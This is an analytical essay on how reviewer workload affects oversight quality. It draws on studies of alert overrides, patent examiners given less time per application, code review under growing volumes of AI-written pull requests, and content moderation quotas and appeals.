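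Hospitals may be able to reduce alerts by changing only a few of the rules that trigger them. At one institution, 1,500 rules produced 3.7 million interrupting alerts in the first half of 2023. Eleven of those rules accounted for nearly half of all overrides, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. Clinicians overrode about 95% of the alerts from these 11 rules and about 75% of the others.

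### Patent examiners who get less time

The hospital studies vary how many warnings a clinician sees, but not how much time the clinician has for each one. The US Patent Office does something close to the latter when it promotes an examiner, because promotion reduces the time allowed per application. Examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, which requires searching earlier patents and publications. The Office expects them to finish each application in a set number of hours, which depends on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts those hours by roughly 10% to 15%.

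A patent examiner who runs out of time will tend to approve an application. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the examiner must grant it unless they can state a reason to refuse, and finding a reason takes work. If applicants had to prove that they deserved a patent, the same time shortage might instead lead to wrongful refusals.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used this arrangement as a natural experiment. They collected 1.4 million applications decided by about 9,000 examiners between 2001 and 2012 and compared each examiner's decisions across grades. This controls for some examiners being more lenient than others. Supervisors also assign applications more or less at random within a technical unit, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive systematically better inventions.

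The table shows the expected hours for an application about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the share of applications granted across all fields. The third column compares the same examiner at different grades, and the fourth also adjusts for years of experience.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Rise after adjusting for experience (points) | Decisions a senior examiner must sign |
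|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – | All |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | All |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 | All |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 | All |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 | All |
| GS-13 with partial authority | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 | All but first decisions |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 | None |

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the grant rate rises by 9 to 19 percentage points from the lowest to the highest of these grades, depending on the method, while the time per application falls by about half. The average grant rate was 68%, so a rise of 19 points is large. They estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as those at GS-7, the Office would grant 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

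Examiners also appear to search less. Every patent lists relevant earlier work, some cited by the applicant and some by the examiner. The examiner's share of these references averaged 54.5%, and was four percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Refusals for obviousness take especially long to write, because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents and explain why the invention was an obvious step from them. Their share of all refusals fell by 4.4 points. Both changes are smaller than the rise in grants, though both measures of effort are rough.

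A higher grant rate could be harmless if the extra patents were good, so Frakes and Wasserman checked how many patents their owners later renewed. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were about 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those granted by GS-7 examiners, and 42 points less likely after eight. The rate of citation by later patents fell from GS-11 onwards but ended close to its GS-7 level.

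The eight-year figure seems too large to come from the extra patents alone. If the grant rate rises from about 54% to 73%, roughly a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 are extra. Even if owners abandoned all of these, the renewal rate would fall by at most about 26 points. Either the other patents also became less valuable, or the estimate includes something besides the effect of promotions. The estimate is also based on fewer promotions, because it covers only patents issued between 2002 and 2005. The renewal figures are reasonable evidence that the extra patents were weaker, but poor evidence of how much weaker.

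*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, a later paper by Frakes and Wasserman (2020), uses European decisions as a more direct measure of the quality of American patents on secondary features of drugs, such as a new dose or a new way of taking a known substance. Most companies that apply for a drug patent in the United States also apply in Europe, where examiners have more time and work in teams. If the European Patent Office refuses an application that the American examiner granted, the American patent is more likely to be invalid.

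The study compared patents granted in the year before a promotion with those granted in the year after. European examiners allowed about 86% of the matching applications across the two years, before adjustment for other factors. The promotion lowered that share by 9.7 points. For patents on the active ingredient itself, the fall was only 2.3 points, which could be chance. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, and the rules on when a new compound is obvious are clearer. The loss of time therefore seems to have hurt most where the judgement was hardest, although the sample included only 162 active-ingredient patents.

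### Separating time from supervision

Promotion changes examiners' signing authority as well as their time. As the last column of the table shows, examiners up to GS-13 need a senior colleague to sign their decisions. With partial authority, they can issue first decisions alone, and at GS-14 they sign everything themselves. They might then grant more patents because no one is checking their work, or because a supervisor would have stopped some of those grants.

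Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rise at the earlier promotions, which cut time without any formal change in supervision. In the third column, 13.5 of the 19 points come before supervision loosens. In the fourth column, which adjusts for experience, only 5.0 of the 10.8 points do, even though the earlier promotions account for most of the lost hours. The last two promotions together cut the time by only about 15% but account for more than half of the rise, so lighter supervision may well explain part of it.

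Frakes and Wasserman doubt that supervisors caused the pattern by informally relaxing at the earlier promotions. Refusals for obviousness, which take the most time, fell more consistently than other kinds. An examiner who was slacking would have less reason to cut back on that kind in particular. Grant rates also jump at a promotion and then decline while the examiner stays at the same grade. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners were granting at a rate about seven points lower than when they reached the grade. If supervision were the cause, supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then slowly become stricter again.

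The best answer comes from a change unrelated to promotions. In February 2010 the Patent Office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application. In the later paper, Frakes and Wasserman report that European examiners then allowed a larger share of the secondary drug patents that the American office had granted, but they found no effect for active-ingredient patents. The promotions had shown the same contrast. Frakes and Wasserman also found that promotions had a weaker effect when the European office had acted first, so that the American examiner might have been able to use its search report. An existing search report saves time, but it wouldn't stop an unsupervised examiner from slacking.

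The fall in quality after a promotion didn't last. Within about a year, the share of secondary drug patents that European examiners also allowed had returned to roughly its earlier level, although the promoted examiners still had less time than before. They may have learned to work faster without missing as much. The researchers found little relationship between the quality of examiners' patents and how quickly they were promoted, which makes it less likely that quality fell because examiners had worked especially carefully to earn the promotion and then eased off.

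If examiners do adapt, a sudden cut in time does more harm than a gradual one. Frakes and Wasserman suggest phasing in the lower hours over a year, or making each cut smaller than 10% to 15%. They accept that experienced examiners need less time than beginners, but not that they need only half as much. They also calculated that giving examiners 50% more time on secondary drug patents would save more on later lawsuits alone than it would cost the Patent Office.

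## Code review before and after AI-written code

AI tools help programmers produce more code than their colleagues can read closely. Code reviewers therefore now have less time for each piece of code, as patent examiners do for each application after a promotion.

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, which shows the lines they have added and removed and explains why. The programmer or a tool picks one or more reviewers, and automated tests run. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the programmer revises the code. Once a reviewer approves the change, which they can do without writing anything, someone merges it into the program. Many projects made review compulsory long before AI agents existed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 75% of projects on the code-sharing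 site GitHub required a review of every contribution.

### Workload, speed and size before AI

In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues tested whether busy reviewers miss more bugs. They examined 28,127 reviews of changes Mozilla developers made in 2013. For each later bug fix, they found the change that had last touched the lines the fix removed, and attributed the bug to that change. By this measure, 54% of the reviews had approved a change that introduced a bug.

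The true figure may be lower, because Mozilla's bug tracker also contains requests for new features, and Kononenko and colleagues had to treat those as bugs too. The figure counts changes that still had a bug after review. It doesn't measure how many other bugs the reviewers caught, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

Kononenko and colleagues then estimated how the chance of missing a bug varied with the reviewer and the code change. The table shows their coefficients converted into percentage points, assuming they used natural logarithms.

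| Difference | All of Mozilla | Core module | Firefox | Firefox for Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviews waiting in the reviewer's queue instead of none | +4 | +5 | +9 | +11 |
| Reviewer has done twice as many reviews before | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Change has twice as many lines | +7 | +7 | +7 | +8 |
| Change needed a "super review" | −14 | −18 | No clear effect | None needed |

Reviewers with longer queues missed more bugs everywhere, but across Mozilla as a whole, doubling the size of a change made more difference than having ten reviews waiting. All the factors together explained only 12% to 17% of the variation. The work was not randomly assigned, so the queues may not have caused the missed bugs. Reviewers with the longest queues may look after the parts of the program where bugs are most common.

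The last row concerns an oversight requirement, Mozilla's rule that changes to its core infrastructure get a second review, called a super review. These changes introduced fewer bugs than similar changes that didn't get one. But Mozilla reserved the role for about 30 of its most experienced developers, so the rule added skilled reviewers as well as a second review.

Reviewers with a long queue may read faster, and reading speed seems to matter. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) by developers using the Personal Software Process, a method in which they log their own defects and review their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects they removed, even after adjusting for their ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly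 two thirds of those in their designs.

The adjustment deals with one objection, that good developers both read slowly and find more defects. It doesn't show that slowing someone down would improve their reviews, because the developers chose their own pace. Finding many defects may also make a review take longer. People who review their own work already know what the code is for, while a colleague has to work it out.

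Requiring a review doesn't ensure that reviewers read slowly enough. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, notes that teams may consistently do all their reviews and still read faster than the recommended rate.

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. This limit comes from Smart Bear's analysis of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, which used Smart Bear's review software. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines.

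The number of defects found per line is a poor measure of attention, though. The article says to expect reviewers to find about 15 defects an hour. A reviewer who found 15 in an hour whatever the size of the change would find 75 per thousand lines in a 200-line change but 15 per thousand in a 1,000-line change, because the same hour covers more code. A commentary on the blog mikeconley.ca calls such a steady rate odd, since the rate should depend on code quality and the reviewer's experience. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line to begin with. The Cisco data support giving large changes more time, but they don't identify a size at which attention breaks down.

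The advice to stop after an hour has even weaker support. The article derives it by combining a limit of 400 lines with a speed of 400 lines an hour, and refers only generally to other studies. mikeconley.ca quotes a finding that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. But if a few reviews turn up very many defects, most reviews will be below average at any speed.

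Cisco also required a review of every change, and its software blocked unreviewed ones. The article gives no figures from before the rule, so we can't use it to measure the rule's effect.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. If the average size grew in the same proportion, each reviewer faced about three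 and a half times as many lines.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The table shows approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Share before | Share at the end | Number before | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50% | 50% | 50 | 150 |
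| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The share of pull requests with a written comment almost halved, but the number with one rose by two thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This fits Naito's account of limited capacity. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful review to give, and the extra pull requests got a quick approval or none. However, a silent approval can follow a careful reading, since good code may need no comment.

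The company decided to require less human review, so overloaded or inattentive reviewers can't explain all of the fall in coverage. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

After human review began, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, adjusted for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers therefore didn't approve AI-written code with less scrutiny than other code. They gave both kinds less attention as the total number of pull requests grew.

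He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are rough because they miss security holes, undiscovered bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. If they are accurate, either the AI reviewers made up for the lost human ones, or the human comments had seldom concerned the kind of fault that makes a team undo a change. The second explanation is plausible, since only 18% of the issues recorded in the Lucent experiment were real defects.

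Faros, which sells analysis of engineering data, reports a much worse outcome. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, to more than five times as long, and the wait for a first review by 156.6%, according to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*

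Faros also found that teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. That figure is an increase, not the share of pull requests that went unreviewed. Developers merged 16.2% more pull requests in total, so if the 31.3% is the increase in the number of unreviewed pull requests, their share rose by only about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%.

Since AI use grew over the two years, most of the low-use quarters are probably early ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in the meantime. The report also leaves out results that weren't statistically significant, so readers can't see which measures showed no clear change. Faros argues that hiring more reviewers only treats a symptom, but it didn't compare teams that had hired more reviewers with teams that hadn't.

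### Agents' code in public projects

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how individual reviewers changed over time. They followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

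Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this. They argue that reviewers who trust the agents for good reason would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. That doesn't follow, because in Lijo's model a reviewer who learns that faults are rare has good reason to spend less time looking for them. Better code also leaves less to comment on, whatever the reviewer's effort. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved.

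The wait between a pull request and its review rose from a median of 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. The wait includes time in the queue, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found what they regard as the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. This needn't conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues, because their data end roughly where this decline begins and the two studies measure different things. Projects could review more of the agents' code while each review became less thorough, as one would expect if they extended review without adding capacity.

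Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent review. A rule that a person must review AI-written code could therefore change very little if developers can approve what their own agents wrote.

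### What reviewers at Microsoft report

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers about their experience. They interviewed 24 developers, choosing most of them for their heavy review loads. In July and August 2026, they also emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code. They used 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only complete responses.

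Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The table shows how often respondents had particular problems and whether this had changed since their colleagues started writing code with AI.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
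| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| A change went in before the reviewer got to it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The written descriptions had improved, but authors apparently understood their own code less well than before. Testing quality hadn't clearly changed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly all users view their email. The team noticed only after merging it. Such code is hard to review because it looks right and passes its tests, so the reviewer needs to know the wider system to spot the problem.

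The survey gives clearer evidence that reviews have become shallower than that people skip them. The last row of the table shows no statistically significant change, though interviewees did describe colleagues who approve as a formality. One said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Among respondents, 56% found review more draining than before, and 53% had less patience for it.

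Less attention to each line could also reflect a better division of work. Among respondents, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as a change's design and purpose. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now catch many small problems before a person looks. Others said the volume forced them to pick what to focus on.

This division only works if the tools catch what people no longer look for. Of the respondents, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

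Of the survey respondents, 82% had used AI to review code. Most AI users said it improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. But none of the survey's four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty. Newman and colleagues suspect that a heavy load leads people to adopt the tools. If so, the correlation can't show whether AI review helps, because its users might have been further behind without it.

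Respondents also chose the two most helpful strategies from those they had used or seen. The last column is the third column divided by the second, which shows roughly what share of the people who knew a strategy chose it.

| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two | Share of those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
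| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| The system blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| The organisation offers training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| The team discusses review culture | 22% | 3% | 14% |

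The third column favours common strategies, since people could choose only what they knew. The last column favours less common ones, because someone who knew only two strategies would put both in their top two. The two most popular strategies do well by either measure, and both add a requirement for the author instead of the reviewer. Assigning more people or hours, the most direct way to add capacity, does rather poorly.

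The Cisco data offer ambiguous evidence that author preparation works. In about 15% of reviews, the author had annotated the code beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these. Writing the annotations might have led authors to find their own mistakes, or the annotations might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the reviewers were still thinking for themselves, but nobody counted the defects that remained.

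The Microsoft survey has the same gap, because it measured how reviewers feel about their work, not what they catch. Some questions asked respondents to compare how often a problem occurs now with what they remembered from before AI, and only about 240 to 320 people answered each of these. People who struggle with reviews may also have been more willing to respond. The interviews and the survey disagreed in places. Interviewees said authors ignored their comments more often than before, while survey respondents said this happened less. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads may see more of the bad cases, so the interviews probably describe the worst-affected reviewers better than the average one.

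### Who bears the cost

AI reduces the work of writing a change more than the work of checking it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents were willing to consider these pull requests, but they wanted a limited change with a reason for it, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. If any of this was missing, the reviewer had to supply it, postpone the change or reject it.

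At Microsoft, 28% of respondents said review interfered with their other responsibilities at least half the time. One interviewee complained of trying to coach an author's AI through the author, with "zero responsibility on the authors".

AI-generated contributions may also hurt newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18% lower than the researchers would have expected without AI-generated contributions. A maintainer with little time can't easily tell a careful beginner from someone who has submitted an agent's output unread, and may turn both away.

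### More code and more required review

Nearly all of this evidence concerns teams that had more code to review under much the same rules. Extra code brings extra faults, so more will get through even if reviewers catch the same share as before. A new requirement to review changes that teams used to merge unchecked can increase the review load just as much, but it adds no faults and gives reviewers a chance to catch some they would otherwise never have seen. Evidence that reviews get shallower as the amount of code grows therefore doesn't show that a review requirement makes software worse.

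At the company that doubled its output, 65 of every 310 pull requests got a human comment at the end, and 99 had no human review. Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes and a quick approval takes two. Requiring a person to approve those 99 would take 198 minutes, which reviewers could free up by turning 11 careful reviews into quick ones. If all the pull requests are equally likely to be faulty, the rule would let more faults through only if a quick approval catches less than a tenth of what a careful review does. That could happen if two minutes aren't enough to work out what a change is for.

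Projects that have changed their rules would provide better evidence, but few studies look at them. Some large projects now require a person to review or take responsibility for AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Chen and colleagues, who found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion in reviews, along with differences in code quality. If requirements wore reviewers out, one would expect less discussion. However, many of these policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI or stay involved themselves, which may discourage careless submissions and so reduce the review load. Projects may also adopt a policy because their maintainers have already begun to look more closely.

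The company that He and colleagues studied relaxed its review rules instead, and the share of changes that developers had to undo did not visibly rise. But automatic approval began only late in the study period, which left little time to discover bugs in the automatically approved changes.

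## Content moderation under quotas

Commercial content moderators, who decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules, usually have a daily target, while code reviewers can often leave a pull request until the next day. The moderators' target limits how long each decision can take, so any step a new rule adds leaves less time for judging content unless the target falls.

Moderators review content that automated systems flag or users report. They compare each item with the platform's guidelines and leave it up, remove it or make it less visible. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* describes fieldwork in India that included 38 interviews with moderators, contracting companies, trade unions and others. Moderators had targets for both quantity and quality, and often had to decide within a few seconds.

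Platforms typically score a moderator's accuracy by having experts audit a random sample of decisions, as three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). The score measures agreement with the auditor, so a decision counts as correct if the moderator and the auditor misread a rule in the same way.

### Nineteen seconds per item

*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on in-depth interviews with 16 commercial moderators in India. The moderators routinely got about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That works out to 19.2 seconds per item without breaks, or 16.8 seconds with an hour of breaks.

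Moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate, which allows 75 wrong decisions per shift. An accuracy score can hide a low detection rate, just as an approval rate can. If 10% of the items in a queue break the rules, a moderator who misses half of them and makes no other mistakes still scores 95%.

The moderators coped by favouring whatever took the least time. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), a summary of the study, describes a session in which the researchers watched one moderator work over a shared screen. Removing a post took two steps, while making it less visible took four. She skipped the items flagged for reduced visibility, such as impersonations, and these often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. The University of Queensland reports that moderators on some platforms were instead more likely to remove such content altogether, because that was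 quicker. The two extra steps could therefore lead to too little action or too much. In *Bias in the Loop*, people likewise accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged.

Another moderator deleted every word the software had highlighted, without considering the context. Her supervisor had told her to do this, so it may not have been automation bias, though it looks like it. Moderators also reduced the long guidelines to short lists of clear violations that they could apply quickly.

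Interviews and screen-sharing are good ways to discover such shortcuts, since a log of decisions wouldn't include someone's reason for skipping an item. But these methods can't measure how often the shortcuts lead to errors, and Chatterjee and colleagues don't report an independent check of the moderators' decisions or a comparison with moderators who had a lower target. The moderators also had low pay, little training and guidelines that kept changing, and one work group got a message that anyone who couldn't meet the targets could leave. Even if their error rate were known, it would be hard to say how much of it came from the number of items they had to review.

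### What five more seconds would cost

Suppose a new rule requires moderators to record which guideline applies before they decide on an item, and this takes five seconds.

| | Items per shift | Time left for each item |
|---|---|---|
| No added step | 1,500 | 19.2 seconds |
| Added step, lower target | 1,190 | 19.2 seconds |
| Added step, same target | 1,500 | 14.2 seconds |

To keep both the volume and the time per item, the employer would need 26% more moderator hours, or about two extra hours per moderator per shift. If the target stays the same, judgement may suffer more than the table suggests, because moderators can't spend all 19 seconds judging. If it takes eight seconds to open an item, work out what it is and click on a decision, the new step cuts the time for judgement from about 11 seconds to 6.

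The same five-second step would matter little where reviewers have more time. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 members of an in-house team at a chat platform they call FanBase. Experienced moderators there had a target of 500 reports a week, which allows up to 4.8 minutes per report in a 40-hour week. That is 15 times as long as the moderators in India had, and the step would use less than 2% of it. FanBase's moderators also got a second opinion before they deleted any very large chat room. They had time for this extra check because it applied only to a few decisions with large consequences. The interviews don't show whether FanBase's moderators were more accurate, and the moderators still found the work extremely taxing.

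Extra steps may also do less harm when moderators can choose when to take them. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people moderate comments on a fictional news site. Some saw softened versions of offensive phrases, and one group could click to reveal the original words. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups. But the experiment drew on only 100 comments, so it is weak evidence about a shift of 1,500.

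Automation can make a quota harder to meet even when no one adds a step. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) cites research finding that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. Suppose an eight-hour shift used to consist of 1,200 easy items that took 10 seconds each and 300 hard ones that took 56 seconds each. If software takes over the easy items and hard ones replace them in the queue, a moderator can properly review only about 514 items per shift. If the target stays at 1,500, the moderator has only about 19 seconds for each item.

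### What platforms' error figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to report on their moderation and lets users challenge decisions about their posts and accounts. A user can first complain to the platform, which must not decide the complaint by software alone, and then go to an independent dispute body.

Platforms reverse many of the decisions that users challenge. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the share at 30% of 165 million challenged decisions. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts it at 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, based on very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Independent bodies side with users more often, deciding 85.5% of 7,770 disputes against the platform in that half-year. Appeals Centre Europe's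 *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the centre overturned about three quarters of the decisions where it could review the content.

People are more likely to appeal decisions they think were wrong, so these are not error rates. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison argue that reversals instead give a minimum number of wrongful removals. In their example, a platform removes a million items and later reverses 47,000 of the removals. If those reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. If 117,500 users had appealed, the reversal rate would be 40%, even though the known errors are only 4.7% of removals. The true error rate could be higher than 4.7%, since some people never appeal and the staff who review appeals may repeat the original mistakes.

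Differences between platforms are just as hard to interpret. TikTok reversed 46.2% of complaints and YouTube 9.6%, according to Maynard. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, judge appeals more strictly, or receive more unfounded complaints. It issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months.

Most importantly for reviewers' attention, the accuracy figures that the DSA requires cover automated moderation, not human reviewers. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and software acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that 97.6% of these automated decisions later proved accurate, which implies about 2.5 million mistakes. Yet Maynard's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in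 the same period. The two numbers may both be right, because users can also complain about suspended accounts and reduced visibility, which the count of removals leaves out. The reasoning of Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison suggests first checking whether both numbers cover the same decisions.

TikTok's reports do not show that staff cuts made its moderation less accurate. The number of moderators in the EU fell from 6,354 to 5,807 by December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. Automated accuracy was 99.1% in the second half of that year and 97.6% a year later, so the error rate nearly tripled. But these figures measure the software's accuracy rather than the human reviewers', and TikTok had also changed what it counted. Its report for the first half of 2025 gave 27.8 million removals under its Community Guidelines.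 The 112 million in the next report also include removals under its advertising and shop rules and, for the first time, comments.

None of these figures links the number of items per moderator to accuracy. A regulator would struggle to work out the link from the reports, because they don't reliably separate human from automated decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the eight largest social media platforms' first standardised reports with 630 million entries in the EU's database of moderation decisions, and found problems with consistency and completeness for all eight platforms. The paper also cites earlier research in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their database entries didn't describe the decisions as fully automated.

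In *Modeling the Modqueue*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024) simulated how volunteer moderators on Reddit work through reports. They measured efficiency, workload and well-being, but left accuracy for later work.

Platforms also differ in how much they rely on people. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison write that software now decides nearly every item within its scope unless the law requires human review, and that people now measure the quality of decisions instead of deciding cases. By contrast, Park and colleagues cite X's 2024 report, in which people handled 99.75% of more than two million removals for hate speech. Where people mainly audit software, their workload affects the software's measured accuracy, since a hurried auditor may confirm a wrong decision. As its workload grew, Appeals Centre Europe more than doubled its review team. It received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026,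 about twice as many as in the previous eleven months.

### Making appeals take more effort

Another way to protect moderators' time is to require more effort from the people who send them work. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2024), in *AppealMod*, tried this on r/pics, a Reddit community of more than 29 million members. Its volunteer moderators can ban a member permanently, and the member can appeal with a single sentence. The moderators then look through the member's past posts, ask questions and sometimes receive abuse in return.

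In a four-month experiment in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 880 banned users to the usual appeal process or to AppealMod. With AppealMod, an automated reply asked users to fill in a form before a moderator saw their appeal. They had to explain what they had done, describe the rule they had broken, say how they would behave in future, and identify which of five sample comments the community would allow. Users who completed the form took a median of just under five minutes.

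| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Abusive appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the appeals that moderators saw by 70%, but they granted nearly as many. A random cut of the same size would have left only about 14 successful appeals. Moderators exchanged about as many messages per answered appeal as before, so their workload fell because they had fewer appeals to handle. They also liked the extra information and asked to use the system for all appeals.

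The experiment doesn't show whether moderators judge better when they have less to review. The same team handled both groups, so a lighter load would have helped with both. Moderators answered 80% of the AppealMod appeals they saw and 60% of the others, but the difference could be because the forms were more informative or because the less serious users had dropped out. The load was also small by commercial standards, since the whole team received fewer than five appeals a day.

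The main objection to such a form is that it may deter people with valid appeals. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be chance, but the numbers are small enough to be compatible with AppealMod reducing successful appeals by about 40% or increasing them by nearly 30%. The form may also have changed who succeeds without much changing the total, by helping some people make a convincing case and deterring others who would have won under the usual process.

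Atreja and colleagues say that the people who gave up were either insincere or abusive. Some evidence supports this, since users whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish the form. But only about 52 of the 311 abandoned appeals were abusive by the researchers' measure. Moderators didn't judge the rest, so nobody knows how many they would have granted. The researchers acknowledge that the English form may have been harder for people with another first language. Moderators could judge a random sample of the abandoned appeals to estimate how many valid ones the form stopped.

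A wrong estimate would matter more on a large platform. Moderators at r/pics granted about one appeal in ten, while the platforms in Maynard's analysis reversed about four decisions in ten, or 17.7 million in six months. If a form reduced successful complaints on those platforms by 13%, the difference in the Reddit experiment, about 2.3 million fewer complaints would have succeeded in that time.

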